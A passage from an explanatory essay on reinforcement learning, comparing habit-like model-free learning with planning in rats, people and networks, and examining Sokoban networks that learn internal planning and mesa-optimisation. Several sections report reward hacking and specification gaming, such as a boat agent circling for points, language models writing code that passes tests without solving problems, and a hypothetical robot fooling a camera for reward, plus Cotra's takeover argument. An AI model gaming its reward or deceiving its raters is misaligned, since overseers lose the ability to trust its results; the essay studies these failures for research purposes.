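On the first trip, the robot's estimate for moving from A to D falls to −0.5, because the move gives a reward of −1 and the stored value at D is still 0. The robot then reaches the parcel, which raises the value of going on to E. On the second trip, the stored value at D is 4.5, so the estimate for moving from A to D rises. After enough trips along both routes, the values at A settle at 8 for D and 2 for B.

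Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, call the use of stored estimates in place of actual returns "bootstrapping". Learning this way can be slow. In a corridor of ten moves with a reward only at the end, the estimated value of the first move doesn't change until the tenth trip.

The robot also has to try actions that look bad. If it always chose the option with the higher value, it would go to B after its first trip through D, because B's value of 0 is higher than D's −0.5. B's value would then fall to −0.5. If the robot broke this tie by choosing B again, B's value would rise to 0 and then towards 2, and the robot would never go back to D. Designers therefore usually make the robot take a random action occasionally.

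### When the parcel disappears

Suppose the values have converged, the robot has stopped taking random actions, and someone permanently removes the parcel at E. A trip to E still ends there, but its return is now −2.

| Trips since the change | Value of choosing D at A | Value of choosing E at D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.125 | −0.375 |

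The first wasted trip doesn't change the value of D at A, because the robot updates that value when it arrives at D, where the stored value is still 9. On later trips, the reduced value stored at D lowers the value of D at A, but that value drops below B's 2 only after the fourth trip. The robot goes to B on the fifth. The four wasted trips returned a total of −8, while four trips to B would have returned 8.

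A planner given the change in advance calculates −2 for D and 2 for B and switches to B immediately. Without that information, it wastes one trip, corrects its map and goes to B on the next. Even with a learning rate of 1, the Q-learning robot would waste two trips.

### The policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy network's numbers, θ, which determine the probability π(a | s) of each action. After an episode, the training procedure makes this change for each action taken:

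θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

G is the return from that step onwards, and b is a baseline, typically an estimate of the expected return. The last term, the gradient, is the direction of change in θ that most increases the log-probability of the action. The update therefore makes an action more likely if the return that follows is above the baseline, and less likely if it is below. The oldest version is REINFORCE. PPO, which is widely used, limits how much each round of training can change the policy.

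Suppose the robot's policy at A depends on a single number θ, and the probability of choosing D is 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0, the robot chooses B and D with equal probability, so its expected return is 5. A trip through D returns 8, which is 3 more than expected. With a baseline of 5 and a learning rate of 0.5, the update raises the probability of D from 0.5 to 0.68. A trip through B returns 2, which is 3 less than expected, so the update lowers the probability of B and also raises the probability of D from 0.5 to 0.68.

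The parcel affects the choice at A after a single trip, without a chain of stored values, because its reward is part of G. But everything else the robot did on the way gets credit too. If it flashed its lights at A before a good trip, training makes flashing more likely. This effect averages out over many trips, as long as flashing is equally common before good and bad ones.

A policy that nearly always chooses the same action can also be slow to change, because the gradient for that action is small. If the robot chooses D with probability 0.99 and the baseline is 8, one trip to the empty E lowers that probability only to about 0.9895.

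### Devaluation experiments in rats

Psychologists have tested whether rats choose by predicting outcomes or by using something like the robot's stored values. In a typical experiment that Daw, Niv and Dayan describe, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food tray for a pellet. The experimenters then reduce the value of the pellets by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with illness. Finally, the rats can press the lever again, but the experimenters withhold the pellets. Otherwise, a rat could learn from the new experience to press less, as the robot learned from its wasted trips.

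A rat that presses a lever because it predicts a pellet should press less as soon as it no longer wants pellets. If the rat instead relies on a stored value for pressing, it should keep pressing, because the value contains no information about which food the lever delivers. Psychologists call the first pattern goal-directed and the second habitual.

After moderate training, rats press less for the devalued food, so a pure Q-learner is a poor model of them. After extensive training with one lever and one food, they press about as much as rats whose food kept its value. But if they have two actions for two different foods, they stay goal-directed even after extensive training. Rats with lesions in the dorsolateral striatum also remain goal-directed despite extensive training, while rats with lesions in part of the prefrontal cortex act habitually even after moderate training.

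Daw, Niv and Dayan propose that the brain runs tree search and stored values in parallel and follows whichever gives the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. Search makes good use of limited experience, since one new observation immediately affects the estimate for every action that leads to it, but each step adds some error. Stored values take more experience to learn, but looking them up adds almost no error. In their simulations, search controls both pressing the lever and entering the food tray early in training. With more training, stored values take over the lever press, while search still controls entering the tray, which is one step closer to the food. Rats show a similar difference, although the evidence is weaker.

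Rats can also learn a maze without any reward. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes experiments in which rats that had explored a maze without reward later learned the way to a reward there faster than rats new to the maze. A Q-learner whose values start at 0 would learn nothing from such exploration, because every prediction error would be 0.

Practice alone does not reliably produce habits. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could earn food by pressing a lever only during a 30-second tone. They were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards, although rats that can press at any time may form a habit within about 360 rewards. In another experiment, rats that earned food in every tone formed a habit, but rats that earned the same number of rewards in a random half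 of the tones did not. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. The reward schedule may also matter. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) rewarded rats according to how many times they pressed, and goal-directed control appeared to grow with training.

The human evidence for habits is weaker. Tricomi and colleagues trained people for either one or three days to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they wanted no more. People trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but people trained for three days did not. However, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to produce habits in people, including attempts to repeat this experiment. *The evaluation of devaluation* suggests that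 some apparent habits in such experiments arise because the procedure barely reduces how much people value the reward, so they still have a good reason to press for it.

*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* used a different test, in which pressing a key no longer raised the chance of reward. In three experiments, people trained for three days reduced their pressing as much as people trained for less time. So there is good evidence that both rats and people can choose actions by their predicted outcomes, but the evidence that long practice replaces this with choosing by stored values is much better in rats.

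### The two-step task

The two-step task is designed to detect both kinds of choice in the same person. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011), 17 people each made 201 pairs of choices. In each pair, a person first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own colour-marked second stage 70% of the time and to the other symbol's stage 30% of the time. There, the person chose between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

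Suppose one symbol leads to green 70% of the time and to blue 30% of the time, and a second symbol does the reverse. A person picks the first symbol, lands on blue by a rare transition, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick the first symbol again, because a reward followed it. A planner becomes more likely to switch, because the second symbol leads to blue more often. If the win raises the planner's estimate of blue's value by 0.1, its estimate for the second symbol rises by 0.07 and its estimate for the first by only 0.03.

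People tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a reward, but they also took into account whether the transition was common or rare. When Daw, Gershman and colleagues fitted a mixture of model-free and model-based values to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. Brain activity in the ventral striatum also reflected both, in proportions that matched people's choices, which counts against a strict separation of the two systems. The researchers had expected this activity to follow model-free predictions alone.

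Later work casts doubt on the 61%. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Hare and Feher da Silva found that people given more detailed instructions made mainly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* offers the explanation that people who misunderstand the task may plan with a wrong model of it, which can make their choices look partly model-free. The original task also gives people little incentive to plan. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* show that planning does not improve performance on it.

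The same difficulty arises with artificial systems, because a planner with an out-of-date map also keeps going to the empty E. An experimenter must make sure the robot has registered the change before concluding anything from its failure to respond.

### Whether stored values contain a plan

People who discuss AI alignment disagree about whether a model-free policy has an implicit plan. Those who think it does can point out that the policy can accept a loss now for a gain later. If moving from A to D gave a reward of −5 instead of −1, the route would still have a total return of 4, and a trained Q-learning robot would still take it. The robot's stored values also favour D at A and then E at D, so one can read the whole route off the table. The robot follows this route because its stored values reflect the reward it received at the end on past trips.

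The case against is that the policy can't evaluate a route it hasn't tried. Suppose a tunnel opens from A straight to E, with the parcel back in place, so that the new route returns 9. A planner with the tunnel on its map takes it on the next trip. The Q-learning robot has a value of 0 for the tunnel and 8 for D, so it enters the tunnel only by a random action. The first trip raises the tunnel's value only to 4.5, and it takes four trips for that value to exceed D's.

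This disagreement is partly about what "anticipating consequences" means. If any estimate of return counts, a Q-learner chooses by anticipated consequences. But the value of 8 at A doesn't show which consequences add up to 8, and the robot never assembles the sequence "D, then E" before it moves. So it fails the first of Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning, although an engineer could write down the sequence from its table.

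We have to test a policy to find out whether it responds sensibly to a new branch. The result is harder to predict for a neural network than for a table, because a network can give reasonable values to new states that resemble old ones. A network trained without an explicit model may even learn to plan internally, as results from the Sokoban agents suggest.

### Habit and intention

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) compares model-free agents with the fast, habitual and intuitive human thought that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1. His System 2 is slow and analytical. A model-free agent looks up an action for the current state much as a person responds to a familiar situation, and neither has to retrace the experience behind the response. Ashton and Franklin warn that psychologists dispute the two-system theory, so the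 comparison adds no scientific support for a two-part AI design.

Ashton and Franklin mainly argue that an agent can act intentionally without planning. People do many intentional things out of habit, such as locking the front door. Ashton and Franklin also consider a legal definition under which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe an action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. They suggest that an agent's reward function could stand in for wanting, and that its training could stand in for the belief, since training made the action more likely when the action led to the outcome. They admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, because the agent cannot predict what its action will do.

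They conclude that model-free agents may count as intentional only when considered together with their training environment. One of the delivery robots learned from reward to go to E, and another learned the same table of moves by copying a courier. Oddly, on this view the two robots could differ in what they intend even if their policies are identical. That distinction may be acceptable in law, where the history of an act often matters, but it is less useful for predicting what either robot will do next.

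Ashton and Franklin also say that explaining or restricting an agent's behaviour requires a model of the world, even if the agent has none. For example, a "shield", a separate program that blocks actions likely to break a rule, often uses a model to check where an action could lead.

### Reward as a training signal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that it is usually a mistake to assume that an agent wants reward, as Ashton and Franklin do when they locate an agent's aims in its reward function. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He doubts that reinforcement learning will usually produce such agents. In a note added in 2023, he limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

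The argument starts from the policy-gradient rule, in which reward scales a change to the network. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens the computations that lead from seeing rubbish to binning it. The robot may later learn what the button does. But its training so far has not made it pursue button presses, so this knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button.

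Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek it, just as natural selection favoured genetic fitness without producing animals that chiefly pursue it. He also points out that selection for reward is equally selection for whatever always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training equally favours seeking reward, the goal or red objects. He adds that an agent that already cares about binning rubbish has a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would train the agent to care about something else.

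Some mathematical results guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest return, but they generally require the agent to try every action in every state often enough. Turner observes that an agent in the real world can't do this and would soon destroy itself if it tried. The robot that never went back to D had the same limitation on a small scale. The argument is weaker if the designers let the agent stumble on the button early, and Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

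The strongest reply concerns cases where training rewards something other than the intended task. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Ajeya Cotra (2022) argues that if human raters make mistakes, an AI that works out what they will reward can score higher than one that does what they intended. Suppose the delivery robot's reward comes from a camera that can't distinguish a full box from an empty one. Whenever the parcel is missing, a robot that seeks reward shows the camera an empty box and collects 8, while a robot that only wants to deliver parcels collects less. Training now favours the reward-seeking robot.

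Even here, a third robot would do as well by learning the habit of showing the camera a box, without caring about reward in general. The reply is therefore strongest when there are many ways to earn undeserved reward, so that one general aim is simpler than a long list of habits. Turner accepts part of this. He says that training on a broad range of tasks may reinforce thinking about reward, because reward is what the tasks have in common, and he expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent. He also says he has not analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model.

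His argument doesn't carry over directly to a system like MuZero, because predicted reward is part of its criterion for choosing actions.

### Game agents that pursued the wrong thing

Experiments with game-playing agents show that an agent can learn to earn high reward without doing the intended task. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Clark and Amodei of OpenAI, describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing and catching fire. It scored about 20% more than human players on average. *Specification gaming* (2020), by Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, collects many such cases and defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended result.

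In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the size and training of agents whose reward was only a proxy for what the designers wanted. The more capable agents often earned more of the proxy reward but did worse by the intended measure. In one traffic simulation where the proxy was average speed, a larger network learned to hold a car on the slip road, which kept traffic on the motorway moving fast but left the cars behind it stuck. Language models have since gamed their scores too, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

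These agents learned to do what the reward function rewarded, but this doesn't show that they wanted reward. The boat may have learned only to steer towards targets. Testing this would require separating targets from points, for instance by running the trained agent in a version of the game where targets give no points.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs past obstacles and monsters to a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but usually ran to the end and ignored the coin. The reward function was correct, and the agents had kept their abilities, but they had learned to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward in training. The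 paper calls this goal misgeneralisation.

In another game, agents needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests gave reward. Keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, the agents collected more than they could use. They had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, not just as a means to reward.

Both results support Turner's point that training can't distinguish between reward and whatever accompanies it. They also count against assuming that an agent trained on reward will seek reward in new situations. But these small networks had no way to learn what a reward signal is or how their training worked, so the results are weak evidence about a system that has learned both. The CoinRun agents may not even have had the end of the level as a goal, since a habit of moving right and avoiding danger would look much the same.

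Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much less likely to ignore the coin when it was placed at random in even a small percentage of training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, studies what happens when such levels are very rare. If the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000, an agent that ignores it loses at most 0.1% of its average return, so ordinary training does little to correct this. The paper instead uses methods that select levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. These methods reduced misgeneralisation in simple grid worlds, though not in every case. They can only amplify a difference that appears in some training level, so they cannot help if the coin is at the end of every level the designers can generate.

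## Planning that develops inside a network trained by reward

The Q-learning robot stores one number for each move, so it has no means of building a plan. A large neural network can carry out more complex computations. Training by reward strengthens whatever computation led to a high return, and on a hard enough puzzle that computation might be a search. The best evidence that this can happen comes from Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle that Bush and colleagues used to test their three conditions for planning.

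### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies usually have four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight area to move in. The network receives a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for each box it puts on a target, -1 for each box it takes off a target, and a small penalty for every step. A program generates the levels at random, so memorised solutions help little on new levels.

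Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban with a policy-gradient method. Their design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is recurrent, so it keeps a memory from one step to the next. The memory is laid out like the game's grid, with a set of numbers for each square. Each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from the numbers for that square and its neighbours. The version that later researchers analysed has three layers and runs through all of them three times, called ticks, before each move. The design has no component that lists possible moves, predicts their results or compares them.

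After a billion training steps, the DRC network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set, compared with 84% for a rival design with built-in simulation of future moves. The DRC network also worked on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained only on levels with four.

Guez and colleagues then made trained networks take no action for up to ten steps at the start of a level. These steps gave the network more ticks of computation but no new information about the level, and it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory had no grid layout, did not improve.

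They treat benefiting from extra time as one of three behavioural signs of planning, along with coping with new situations and learning from little data. They deliberately avoid a definition that depends on what happens inside the network, and ask whether we should deny that a near-perfect imitation of a planner is planning. But a set of learned shortcuts that takes several ticks to settle could also benefit from extra time, and ruling that out required looking inside the network.

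### Reading a plan from the network's memory

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC network for 250 million steps, then examined it for signs of planning. They guessed that any planning it did would be square by square, so they looked for two facts about each square. The first was the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the second was the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each fact could take the value up, down, left or right, or never if the event would not happen later in the level.

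Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read these facts from the network's memory. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square, and had only 160 adjustable weights, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle on its own. These probes did far better than similar probes given the puzzle instead of the network's memory. When the researchers drew the predictions on the grid as arrows, most of the arrows joined into paths leading the player to the boxes and the boxes to the targets.

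The way the arrows develop is better evidence of planning than their presence, because the robot that carries the itinerary "A, D, E" also stores its future moves without planning them. The arrows spread forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, along several paths at once. In some levels, the network starts with a short route for a box, then switches to a longer one because the short one is blocked. In others, it changes which target a box will go to. It also revises its plan when the researchers add or remove walls during a level, whereas the Q-learning robot could not evaluate a new tunnel until it had gone through it.

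Bush and colleagues also held the player still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over 1,000 levels, the arrows matched the player's later moves increasingly well during those ticks. This shows that the network was settling on a plan, but not that the plan was good. The extra time also helps the network solve more levels, however, so the plans probably improve too.

The arrows and the benefit from extra time appear together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million training steps for the first 50 million. The copies whose memory held the arrows more clearly also gained more from five extra steps of thinking. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It then grew for hard levels and shrank for medium ones, presumably because the network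 learned to solve more of the medium ones without extra time.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the player in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. Without interference, the network takes the short route. They changed the numbers in its memory to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to mark the first move of the long route. They counted a success only when the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also made changes of similar size in random directions.

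| Layer changed | Player's route: probe directions | Player's route: random directions | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Changes along random directions sometimes worked too, perhaps because they disrupted the short route, but their success varied widely from one set of directions to another. Changes along the probe directions worked much more often, especially for the player's route. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the network also redrew its other arrows to continue along the long route, so the change altered the plan and not just the next move.

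This is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. Bush and colleagues have less evidence that it evaluates them, since they rely on example levels where it abandons a poor route. A later study of the network's weights shows how it does this.

### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a DRC network trained for two billion steps. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. A channel is one of these numbers taken across the whole grid, so the network has 96 channels. The researchers inspected them all and identified 59 as "path channels", which store future movements. For example, one channel is active on the squares from which the player will push a box to the right.

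Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network store two plans for the same square, for instance when one box will cross it going right and another will later cross it going down.

To check that these channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly cleared the channels' stored values, leaving only what the network could recompute from a single view of the level. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

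The network builds its plan through four processes, which run side by side across the grid:

1. Start: the network marks short pieces of path next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. Extend: small grids of weights, called kernels, lengthen each piece by one square at a time. Some kernels extend paths forwards from boxes, and others extend them backwards from targets. The kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn.
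3. Prune: walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these values back along the path and erase it.
4. Select: if two directions compete at the same square, each weakens the other, and the one that starts slightly stronger takes over.

Suppose a box is six squares from a target along a clear corridor. If a path grows by one square per round from each end, the two pieces meet after three rounds. A path that grew only from the box would take six rounds.

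Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the network pruned a plan in one large level. A path growing backwards from the target went straight through a junction, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. The negative value from that wall spread back along the path and weakened it at the junction. A new path then grew along the other branch and connected with the box. When the researchers made the negative values near the wall positive, the network drew a route through the wall. They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels where part of a plan had faded next to a negative value. Making that value positive stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-range channels, but in only 48.9% for the short-range ones, where negative values also have other uses.

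They also tested the selection process by removing the connections through which "down" and "right" weaken each other. In a level with two equally good routes, the network then kept both active instead of choosing one.

So the network rejects a route because of where the route would lead, which meets the condition that a planner must evaluate its plans. Its kernels also contain part of a world model, since they encode that pushing a box to the right moves it one square to the right. The network learned this partial model even though the researchers trained it with a model-free method.

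Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers repair a failure. The network could solve a zigzag level on grids up to 15 squares wide, but not on larger ones, because long paths faded before they connected. Making the weights that maintain and extend paths 20% stronger let it solve the zigzag on grids up to 25 squares wide.

### Is the network a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues say that their network is a mesa-optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced this term and defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Training is itself an optimiser, because it searches through possible network weights. A network produced by training is a mesa-optimiser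 if it runs its own search.

The two searches can have different objectives. The base objective is the criterion used in training, usually the expected return in reinforcement learning. The mesa-objective is the criterion that the trained network uses in its own search. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to produce good results in training, so the network could pursue something other than the base objective in a new situation.

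Something can produce good results without being an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do that.

They expect mesa-optimisers to be more likely when a network faces very varied tasks, and they offer a simple model of why. Suppose training has a total amount of optimisation P to spend, and there are N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. The network can also do an amount of optimisation x by searching once it is in a particular situation, but training must spend f(x) to produce a network that can do this. The optimisation that each situation receives is then

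(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000, and producing a search that adds 20 in each situation uses 100 of it. With one situation, training gives 1,000 without search and 900 + 20 = 920 with it. With ten situations, training gives 100 per situation without search and 90 + 20 = 110 with it. Search helps when there are more situations because training effort is divided among all of them, while the search can focus on the current one.

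Sokoban fits this account well, because Taufeeque and colleagues' network trained on 900,000 levels. Hubinger and colleagues also expect recurrent memory to help, since it gives a search more time and somewhere to keep partial results. In 2019 they thought mesa-optimisation would occur mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. If Taufeeque and colleagues are right, the DRC design, which Guez and colleagues had published a few months earlier, was already enough to produce it.

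The network clearly searches, but it's harder to say whether it explicitly represents an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the values in the path channels serve as an objective. Targets raise these values, obstacles lower them, and the network follows the path with the higher values. But the same values also represent the path itself, and the researchers do not identify a separate score for each complete plan. Hubinger and colleagues' definition doesn't settle whether this is explicit enough, and they acknowledge there is no general, precise definition of an optimiser.

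Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that the learned values differ from the training reward. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, so a longer route should have a lower value. But the path channels don't record a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because paths grow one square at a time and the shorter one tends to connect first.

To show this, they started the network with two partly drawn routes in its memory, one of length 13 and the other of length 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer route, which reached the target with stronger activity. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter route. Choosing the longer route is a small mistake, because six extra steps at a penalty of 0.1 each reduce the total reward by only 0.6, compared with the reward of 10 for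 finishing.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network has learned slightly different values from those in its reward, though harmlessly in this case. But the network might instead have the same objective as its reward and pursue it with a method that takes little computation but fails when someone tampers with the network's memory. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also suspect that the part of the network that estimates the return counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network has information about path length but doesn't use it to choose a route.

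It is therefore reasonable to call the network a mesa-optimiser in a loose sense, since it searches for ways to get boxes onto targets. It is less certain what its objective is. One could test this more directly by marking an empty square as a target in the network's memory and seeing whether the network plans to push a box there. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

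### Recurrent agents in other tasks

In Sokoban, the level is small and the network sees all of it. In ForageWorld, a simulated world of 96 by 96 squares, an agent sees only its surroundings. It has to find food and water and avoid predators, and the patches of food run out and refill slowly. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained a standard recurrent network on this task with PPO. They also trained it to estimate its position relative to its starting point, but not to plan or predict the future.

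The agent first explored each new world in loops that returned to the start, then moved more directly between patches of food it had found. It tended to return to patches it had visited recently and to those that had yielded more food. The researchers could use the network's memory to predict the agent's position with high accuracy at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, which they take as a strong sign of planning.

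This is weaker evidence than the Sokoban studies provide. An agent's future position can be predictable even if it doesn't plan, just as you can predict where a guard who walks the same round every night will be in an hour. Showing that the agent plans would also require evidence that it compares possible routes, and that changing the predicted route inside the network changes where it goes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell planning from a simple rule, such as heading for remembered food, by behaviour alone.

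Other recurrent agents have learned to behave like planners on the two-step task that psychologists use with people. Wang and colleagues trained networks by model-free reinforcement learning on many tasks with a common structure, an approach known as meta-reinforcement learning. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains how this produces two kinds of learning. Training slowly adjusts the network's weights over many tasks. The network can then learn a new task quickly with its weights fixed, because its changing internal activity works as a second learning method.

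The second method can differ greatly from the one that trained the network. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), a network trained without a model showed the pattern of choices that psychologists attribute to planning, such as switching symbols after a win that followed a rare transition. Without information about its recent rewards, the network performed at chance. In 2018, Wang and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex works in a similar way.

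The paper says only that the behaviour reflects model-based control under the usual interpretation in neuroscience. A network could produce the same pattern with a short rule: repeat the first choice after a common win or a rare loss, and switch after a rare win or a common loss. This rule reflects the structure of the task, but a network could follow it without predicting what either choice will lead to. As with ForageWorld, we would need to look inside the network to tell whether it plans.

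### When reward favours thinking

The DRC network computes for three ticks before every move, whether or not the move requires them. An agent that could choose when to think would face a trade-off, because thinking delays reward. Hanna and Corrado (2025) analyse this choice mathematically in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* They define thinking as actions that bring no reward and leave the outside world unchanged, but lead the agent to act better afterwards. In their model, the agent has a "thought state" separate from the state of the world, and at each step it either acts in the world or changes its thought state.

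"When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?" proves that the best possible policy never includes thinking steps, because each one would delay an action the agent could take at once. But training starts from a worse policy, and it can favour thinking if the agent already has a better way of acting that it would use after changing its thought state.

Suppose an agent is three moves from a goal worth 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. At first, it always walks away from the goal in thought state X and straight to it in thought state Y. Being in Y is worth 0.9² = 0.81, because the reward comes on the third move. Switching from X to Y takes a move, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Taking one step towards the goal without switching is worth nothing, because the agent would then walk away again. So training first teaches it to switch. As training continues, the agent also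 learns to walk to the goal while in X. This is worth 0.81, more than switching, so it stops switching.

Thinking therefore depends on what the agent can do before training by reward begins. Hanna and Corrado tested this on a five-by-five grid. They first trained a network to imitate an agent that wandered between two opposite corners and output "A" when it set off for one corner and "B" when it set off for the other. They then used REINFORCE to train the network to visit both corners in order, with a reward only at the end.

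The network that could still output the letters learned much faster than a version that could not. After training, it output "A", went to the first corner, output "B" and went to the second. Networks without the earlier training never learned the task, whether or not they could output letters. The version that had the earlier training but no letters eventually learned it, apparently because a few moves toward a corner could also trigger the habit of continuing to it.

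The letters here select a habit, and the agent does not have to predict where the habit leads. Hanna and Corrado say that their model of thinking involves no look-ahead or search. So reward can teach an agent to think in their sense without teaching it to meet the three conditions for planning.

They also argue that language models meet the requirement for reward to favour thinking. They asked 11 models to add five four-digit numbers, with and without the correct partial sums in the prompt. The partial sums improved every model's accuracy, in one case from 0.9% to 95.2%, but they left only one addition to do. The result shows that correct intermediate steps help a model, but not that it would write correct steps by itself.

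The DRC network seems to face a similar trade-off, although Sokoban falls outside Hanna and Corrado's proofs, which assume that rewards are never negative. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the network often pauses for a few steps before acting, and that its plan changes faster during these pauses. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, a five-step pause reduces the total reward by 0.5. If we count only the reward of 10 for finishing, the pause is worthwhile if it raises the chance of solving the level by more than five percentage points.

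### How far the Sokoban results extend

The DRC network suits Sokoban unusually well. Its memory is a grid of the same shape as the game's, and its kernels can carry information one square at a time, which is also how boxes move. The recurrent network without this layout solved only 74% of the easiest test levels after a billion steps, and extra thinking time did not help it. So training by reward can produce a planner, but the network's design may make one much easier to find.

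Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main structures in four more DRC networks that started from different random weights. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a DRC network that plays a simplified Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban network with a different design and no recurrent memory. Other researchers have found signs of look-ahead in chess networks and language models, which learned in other ways. But Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

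Even the Sokoban network is only partly understood. Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a clear meaning for 21 of its 96 channels. They cannot yet explain how it decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes its plan. Finding a network's plan would probably be harder still in a task such as booking a trip, which has no grid on which to draw the arrows.

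## Chess networks trained to copy the results of search

The Sokoban network learned to plan without examples of plans, but the network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built on AlphaZero's method, learns from the results of tree search. The search chooses the moves in the training games, and the network learns to predict which moves the search favoured. Once trained, the network can choose a move in a single pass, without building a tree.

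A chess network trained to copy the results of search may have learned only patterns in those results, such as that a certain kind of sacrifice usually works, or it may have learned to do some of the looking ahead itself.

### How search becomes training data

As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Leela's training follows AlphaZero's, so the target probability for a move a is its share of the search's visits:

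t(a) = N(a) / Σ N(b)

N(a) is the number of times the search took move a from that position, and the sum covers all legal moves b. Training then adjusts the network's own probabilities, π(a), to reduce the cross-entropy

−Σ t(a) log π(a)

which is lowest when π(a) equals t(a) for every move. The part of the network that estimates the result of the game is called the value head.

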